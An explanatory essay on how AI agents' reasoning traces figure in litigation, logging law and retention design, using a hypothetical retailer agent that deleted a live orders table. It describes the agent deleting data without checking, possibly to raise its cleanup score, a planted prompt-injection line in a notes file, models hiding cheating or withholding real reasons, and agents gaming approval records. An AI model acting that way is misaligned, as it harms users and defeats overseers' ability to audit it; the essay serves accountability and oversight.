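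Judges refuse some requests. In the same litigation, OpenAI wanted material from the New York Times' internal AI tools. The newspaper argued that reviewing about 80,000 entries would take more than 1,300 hours, and Mondaq's *Litigation Minute* reports that Judge Wang denied the request as irrelevant and disproportionate. At two hours each, someone could read 650 of the retailer's traces in 1,300 hours. It would be easy to resist a demand for a million traces on this basis, but not a demand for the one trace in which the agent deleted the orders.

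Later rulings have drawn finer distinctions. In *Villanueva v. Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department*, decided in September 2026, an expert witness had used ChatGPT to prepare his report. The court made him disclose ChatGPT's summaries of earlier cases but protected his prompts and drafts because they revealed his own thinking about the litigation, according to National Law Review's *An Expert's AI History Is Not an Open Book*. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, a magistrate judge ordered a search for an expert's prompts, but the order was on hold pending review, according to National Law Review's *The Next eDiscovery Challenge*.

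None of these rulings concerned the reasoning of an agent working for a company. The protection in *Villanueva* would probably not help the retailer keep its agent's trace private, because it covers preparation for a lawsuit and the agent was cleaning up a database. If the retailer's lawyers later used a second agent to analyse the incident, they would have a better case for protecting its reasoning.

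### First-person prose in front of a jury

A reasoning trace is easier to quote against a company than a list of commands. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off* gives the example of an agent that suspects a customer of exploiting the refund policy, considers denying the claim, then passes it to a human because denial might be unfair. An engineer would see a safeguard working, but the customer's lawyer could read out only the suspicion and the plan to deny the claim to make the company look hostile.

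This is one blogger's opinion, and US evidence rules offer some protection against the risk. If one side introduces part of a document, the other side can normally insist on including any other part that fairness requires, such as the sentence in which the agent rejected the plan. A judge can also exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

It is also uncertain whether a trace could count as an admission by the company. The rules allow a party to use its opponent's statements, including those of employees about their work, but they define a statement as something a person expresses. A model isn't a person, so a court might treat the trace as the output of a machine and ask whether the process that produced it is accurate. The retailer's lawyers could then cite the evidence that models don't always state their real reasons. But a jury that has just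 heard "this table may be live, deleting anyway" may give that evidence little weight.

Stored traces can also hurt a company by showing that it had a warning. Suppose the agent wrote in fifty earlier runs that it was deleting tables without checking whether anyone used them, and the retailer kept these traces but never read them. A customer's lawyer could argue that the retailer should have known about the danger, whether or not the agent's stated reasons were its real ones. A company that keeps traces therefore has a reason to search them occasionally for obvious problems.

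### What a missing record costs

If the retailer deleted the reasoning, the action log would still show the most damaging fact, that its agent deleted the orders. The database would show this even without the log. Without the reasoning, the customers' lawyers could blame a careless instruction, and the retailer would have less evidence to answer them with.

The trace could help the retailer's claim against the developer if it shows that the agent knowingly ignored a limit, or hurt that claim if it shows that the instruction was too vague to follow. The retailer can't know in advance which traces will help, and deleting them all early destroys the helpful ones along with the harmful ones.

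A company loses much of its freedom to delete records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if a company should have preserved electronic information, lost it because it failed to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm. If the court finds that the company meant to deprive the other side of the information, it can tell the jury to assume the information was unfavourable, or decide the case against the company.

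The distinction gives companies a good reason to delete traces on a regular schedule. A company will rarely face sanctions for losing a trace that expired under an ordinary policy before anyone expected a claim. If an employee deletes the same trace the day after customers complain, the deletion will look like an attempt to hide something, even if the text was harmless. The rule also concerns lost information, so a deployer that never asked for reasoning summaries would not normally face sanctions for failing to create them.

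This limits what early deletion can achieve. If the retailer notices the missing orders promptly, it has to keep the trace of that run whether the trace helps or not. A short retention schedule mainly deletes the traces of earlier runs and of incidents nobody has noticed yet, and an investigator would need those traces to find out how long the problem had existed.

The retailer would have to act quickly after discovering the loss. It should switch off automatic deletion, save any encrypted blocks from the run, and ask the developer in writing to preserve the readable reasoning before the developer's copy expires.

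## What logging rules require and how retention can be arranged

A company that expects a lawsuit has to keep the records it already has. Logging rules determine whether it had to record an agent's reasoning in the first place, and most of them were written for events such as logins, queries and payments.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging duties in the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Under Article 12, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations that could create a risk or lead to a substantial modification of the system, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

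Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't use the word "reasoning". It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article's stated purpose is "traceability", but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the Act never defines the term.

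A company that logs its agent's actions but not its reasoning would probably comply. A log of tool calls can serve all three purposes reasonably well, and *Record-keeping*, aai-institute's guide to the Act, says the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A regulator could still argue that some reasoning counts as an event, because a sentence like "this table may be live, deleting anyway" is relevant to identifying a risk.

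Article 14 offers a better argument for recording reasons. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty and still fail to support oversight, if it lacks the information the overseer needs to make a decision. An overseer who sees only that an agent refused a loan can't tell whether it relied on the applicant's income or on a line planted in the application. This argument supports keeping an adequate record, which need not be the raw trace. Since Article 14 concerns oversight during use, a company could let a monitor read the reasoning live and store none of it.

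Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 19 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 26(6) applies to the deployer. A retailer that builds its own agent on a model it buys from a developer could be both provider and deployer.

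Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Only the model's developer has the reasoning in readable form, and it may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the system. So even if raw traces counted as logs, the retailer might have to keep only encrypted blocks that it can't read. Regulators would have the same problem, because Article 21(2) gives them access only to logs under the provider's control. Article 25 requires providers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access a provider needs to comply, but a supplier could argue that a log of events is enough.

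These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Even then, the retailer's cleanup agent would probably not be high-risk, so the Act would not require a log of the deletion.

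### Rules for frontier developers

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models does mention reasoning. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should give independent evaluators access to the models' chains of thought, if available, as part of monitoring after release. This helps people who study a model's general risks, but it gives customers no right to their own agents' traces, and a developer can provide the access without keeping any traces from ordinary use.

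The code also asks developers to analyse the root cause of serious incidents, including which outputs led to the harm and what contributed to them, and to keep the documentation for at least five years. A raw trace would help with that analysis, but the code doesn't require a developer to have kept one. The threshold for a serious incident is high, so a lost table of orders would rarely qualify.

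California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. One type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The model's reasoning would often be the best evidence of such deception, but the law doesn't require developers to keep it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. The short deadline is a practical reason to keep reasoning traces, but neither law sets a retention period for them.

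### Technical standards

European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard for Article 12, and a public consultation on the draft ended on 20 August 2026. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that the EU asked these bodies to cover the elements of Article 12, which gives them little reason to add a requirement to log reasoning. The published scope of ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, also concerns events. A security checklist from OWASP, a non-profit organisation, calls for logging the approver, time, parameters and outcome of security-critical actions, but an investigator could not learn the agent's reason for an action from such a log.

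The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, asks for more. Its *AI Principles* recommends that, where possible, logging be sufficient to audit the "prompt inputs and reasoning process" behind an output. This guidance is not binding, and a deployer that receives only encrypted reasoning could fairly say that logging more was not possible.

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, makes recording reasoning optional. Its conventions for generative AI include a place for reasoning in a model's output, but software should leave out message contents by default. Cloudflare, which uses these conventions, warns that even when contents are recorded, size limits may cut long reasoning short and its traces are not a complete record of a conversation.

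Two drafts submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, treat reasoning very differently. Anyone can submit a draft, so neither carries the IETF's endorsement. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) gives reasoning its own type of entry, alongside messages, tool calls, tool results and system events. The entry can hold readable or encrypted text. Because some agents don't expose their reasoning, a valid record may contain none. The draft, which expired on 29 August 2026, recommends keeping records for at least 12 months.

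In *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a log entry for a decision can include a hash of the agent's reasoning, but not the text itself. The hash is a string of 64 characters computed from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice any change to the text gives a different one, but nobody can turn the hash back into the text. Inputs, outputs and tool parameters also appear only as hashes, so a deployer that wants the originals has to store them in a separate system.

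For the deleted table, this log would record the agent's call to the database tool at step 58 and a hash of the command. Because the retailer has a limited number of tables, an investigator could guess possible commands and compare their hashes with the one in the log. Guessing 40,000 tokens of reasoning is impossible, but if somebody else had kept the text, the investigator could use its hash to check that nobody had altered it. A retailer that receives only encrypted reasoning can't compute that hash, so the developer would have to supply it.

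I am cautious about the draft's claim to meet Article 12. Its checklist treats the four items for biometric identification as if they applied to every high-risk system. The August revision by Sharif still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act fully applies, although the EU had postponed the high-risk duties the month before. The revision does add a useful requirement that, in a high-risk system, the software must write a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as a database.

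AWS comes closest to recording reasoning by default. Its AgentCore service automatically captures agents' reasoning chains, and AWS's recommended log format has a field for "decision rationale", although the same guidance warns about personal data. However, AgentCore can capture only what the model returns, so with a closed model it may record only a summary of the reasoning or none of it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that can reconstruct an agent's decision chain. The rules support this claim fairly well if a decision chain is a sequence of steps. If it also includes the reasons for each step, only some of the voluntary standards come close to supporting the claim, and those standards depend on what the developer chooses to release.

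### Typed reasons in place of free text

AWS doesn't specify who should write the rationale or what it should contain. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a fixed format, Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence, with separate fields for the claim, its type, the evidence for it, possible objections, missing evidence and a verdict. Under this proposal, the software must not make any lasting change until such a record exists.

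Before step 58, the retailer's agent might have written this simplified record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | This table is an unused copy |
| Type of claim | Factual |
| Evidence | The backup listing at step 31 contains a table with the same name |
| Missing evidence | When anyone last wrote to the table |
| Verdict | Defer |

The software that controls deletions would read the verdict and hold the command until someone had checked the last write. Chang and Chang also require the software to withhold the action if the record is incomplete or unreadable. In this case, the record could have prevented the table's deletion, and it would have been much easier to search than 30,000 words of reasoning. The retailer could also collect such records from a closed model, if the developer's classifiers did not block them.

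The weakness of a structured reason is that it is still the model's own statement. An agent that wanted to delete the largest table to raise its score could make the same claim and cite the same backup, and a check would confirm that the backup contained the name. Chang and Chang discuss a similar objection, that an unreliable generator would be auditing itself. They answer that the format makes the model a proposer whose claims the rest of the system can check. The system can check whether the table is a copy, but not the agent's motive.

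The form may be worse evidence of the agent's motives than free text. The agent fills it in to get permission, so it has an incentive to leave out anything that might lead to a refusal. Training agents to get their records accepted would create the same kind of pressure that taught OpenAI's coding model to stop writing about its cheating. The agent might also leave out the passing doubts and abandoned plans that METR found useful in raw traces.

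Nobody has yet shown that the format works in practice. Chang and Chang describe their main example, a flood rescue, as an illustration and leave the full evaluation to future work. For now, I would treat a typed record as a useful addition to the action log, but not as a replacement for the reasoning trace.

### Between keeping everything and keeping nothing

The agent must not be able to alter the records a deployer keeps. One option, which Hood (2026) proposes in *AGTP-LOG*, is a log that only its operator can sign. An unaltered record can still be incomplete, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking for this separately. For raw traces, a rough check is to compare their length with the developer's token count.

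A deployer can then choose among several arrangements, or combine them:

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who can read it | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short period for all traces, with a hold after an incident | The deployer, in whatever form it receives | The deployer, unless the text is encrypted | Staff time to manage holds | Nobody notices the damage until the period has ended |
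| Longer period for high-stakes actions | The deployer | The deployer, unless the text is encrypted | Personal data stays in storage for longer | The harm comes from an action that nobody listed |
| Random sample | The deployer | The deployer, unless the text is encrypted | Very little | The sample misses the run that did the damage |
| Developer-held traces, released to an auditor | The developer | The developer and the auditor | The auditor's fees and the developer's staff time | The developer deletes the trace, delays or releases only part of it |
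| Encrypted deposit | An independent depositary | A reader the parties appoint | Fees and the management of keys | The deposit is faulty, or key holders lose their keys or collude |

The first arrangement depends on how long it takes to discover damage. AWS suggests keeping logs used to investigate incidents for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. The retailer could start with its own incident history to choose a retention period. If it discovered 19 of its last 20 database incidents within 60 days, keeping reasoning for 90 days would leave some margin. At 1,000 runs a day, 90 days of reasoning would take only 14.4 gigabytes.

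The hold should cover the run that did the damage and any earlier runs that read the same notes file or used the same backup, because an investigator would want those too. Software should start the hold when someone restores a table from backup, because staff trying to recover live orders may not think of the log settings.

The retailer's list of high-stakes actions could begin with deletions, payments, permission changes and messages to outsiders. It should keep all the reasoning from any run that includes a listed action. Keeping only step 58 would lose what the agent wrote about the notes file at step 12 and the backup at step 31. If 2 per cent of the 1,000 daily runs included a listed action, the retailer would keep about 7,300 traces a year instead of 365,000. The list would not cover harm caused by a series of routine steps, such as copying customer details into a ticket that too many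 employees could read.

Random sampling is poor insurance against a single incident. A 1 per cent sample has only a 1 per cent chance of including the run that deleted the orders. Sampling is better for behaviour that recurs. If the retailer keeps a share s of its runs, and the behaviour occurs in k of them, then:

chance of keeping at least one example = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

A random 1 per cent sample of runs has about a 39 per cent chance of including at least one with the behaviour if it occurs in 50 runs, and about a 95 per cent chance if it occurs in 300. The sample also supplies ordinary runs for comparison. The retailer should sample whole runs, because a 10 per cent sample of individual steps would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including all three crucial steps. It can also choose which runs to keep after they end, saving every run with a deletion and a sample of the others.

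The fourth arrangement resembles METR's inquiry at OpenAI, but a customer would need to agree terms with the developer in advance. The contract could require the developer to preserve a raw trace within a day of a customer's report, and to give an independent auditor the trace of the whole run. The auditor should be free to choose its own tools and to tell the customer what it found. An auditor's visit is expensive for one small incident, so customers might share an auditor or use this arrangement only when a loss exceeds a certain amount.

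The developer could make this scheme more trustworthy by returning a hash of each raw trace as the model writes it. The hash would reveal almost nothing about the reasoning, especially if the developer added random characters to the trace before hashing it, so that nobody could test guesses. The developer would later give the auditor those characters along with the trace, and the auditor could confirm that nobody had edited the text since it was hashed. The hash would not prove that the developer had recorded the right text.

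### How an encrypted deposit could work

A developer can still refuse an auditor, so a customer may want a readable copy held elsewhere. Software buyers use a similar arrangement called escrow, in which an independent firm holds a supplier's source code and may release it if the supplier goes out of business. For an agent's reasoning, the developer would encrypt a separate copy of the trace with a new key, deposit it, and split the key among several parties. A separate copy is needed because only the developer has the key to the encrypted blocks that customers already receive.

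Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, can split the key so that any two of three parties can recover it. The developer treats the key as a number K, picks a random number a, and computes:

f(x) = K + ax (mod p)

Here p is a large prime number, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after division by p. The depositary receives f(1), the retailer receives f(2), and the developer keeps f(3). In a toy example with K = 7, a = 5 and p = 101, the three shares are 12, 17 and 22. The depositary's and retailer's shares differ by 5, so together they can subtract 5 from 12 to recover the key, 7. Someone with only the 12 learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits it. Real keys would be far too large to guess.

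The retailer and the depositary could therefore open the trace even if the developer objected. To protect the developer, the depositary could combine the shares on its own machines and show the text only to an appointed reader under a confidentiality agreement. The developer would have to trust the depositary to follow these rules, and might reasonably hesitate, because a store of raw traces from many customers would be an obvious target for anyone trying to copy the developer's models. The depositary would also hold any personal data in the traces.

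A developer might deposit blank or incomplete text by mistake, and nobody would find out until they needed it. Opening some deposits occasionally as a test could catch this. If a tenth of deposits were faulty, opening 20 at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of revealing at least one fault.

### The deleted table under two arrangements

In this example, the retailer notices the missing orders 14 days after the run. Under the first arrangement, it keeps action logs with contents, summaries and encrypted blocks for 90 days. The hold stops all of these from expiring, and the retailer asks the developer to preserve the raw trace. If the developer normally keeps its copy for 30 days, the request arrives 16 days before that copy would expire.

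The retailer then searches the logs and finds 40 earlier runs in which an agent read the planted line and could have deleted the table, but didn't. If the line made an agent delete the table even 10 per cent of the time, and the runs were independent, the chance of no deletions in 40 runs would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. The planted line therefore looks like an unlikely cause, unless something about the last run made the agent more susceptible. The summaries may help if they show agents noticing the line and dismissing it.

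The retailer can also use the saved blocks to question or rerun the agent, but it may still be unable to tell whether the error came from a misreading or from a mistaken belief about the backup. If the retailer had noticed the loss only after 100 days, the logs, summaries and blocks would all have expired.

With an encrypted deposit, the retailer reports the loss and sends its share of the key to the depositary. An independent reader reviews the actions first, then the trace. At step 12 the agent had written "odd line, not from user, ignore". Before the deletion at step 58 it wrote "orders dup in bkp? drop ok, frees most".

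The reader can tell the retailer that the agent noticed the planted line and rejected it, then deleted the table because it seemed to be a copy, without checking whether it was. The reader can quote those two passages and keep the rest confidential. The words "frees most" leave open whether the cleanup score also influenced the agent, and the retailer would have to test that with a rerun.
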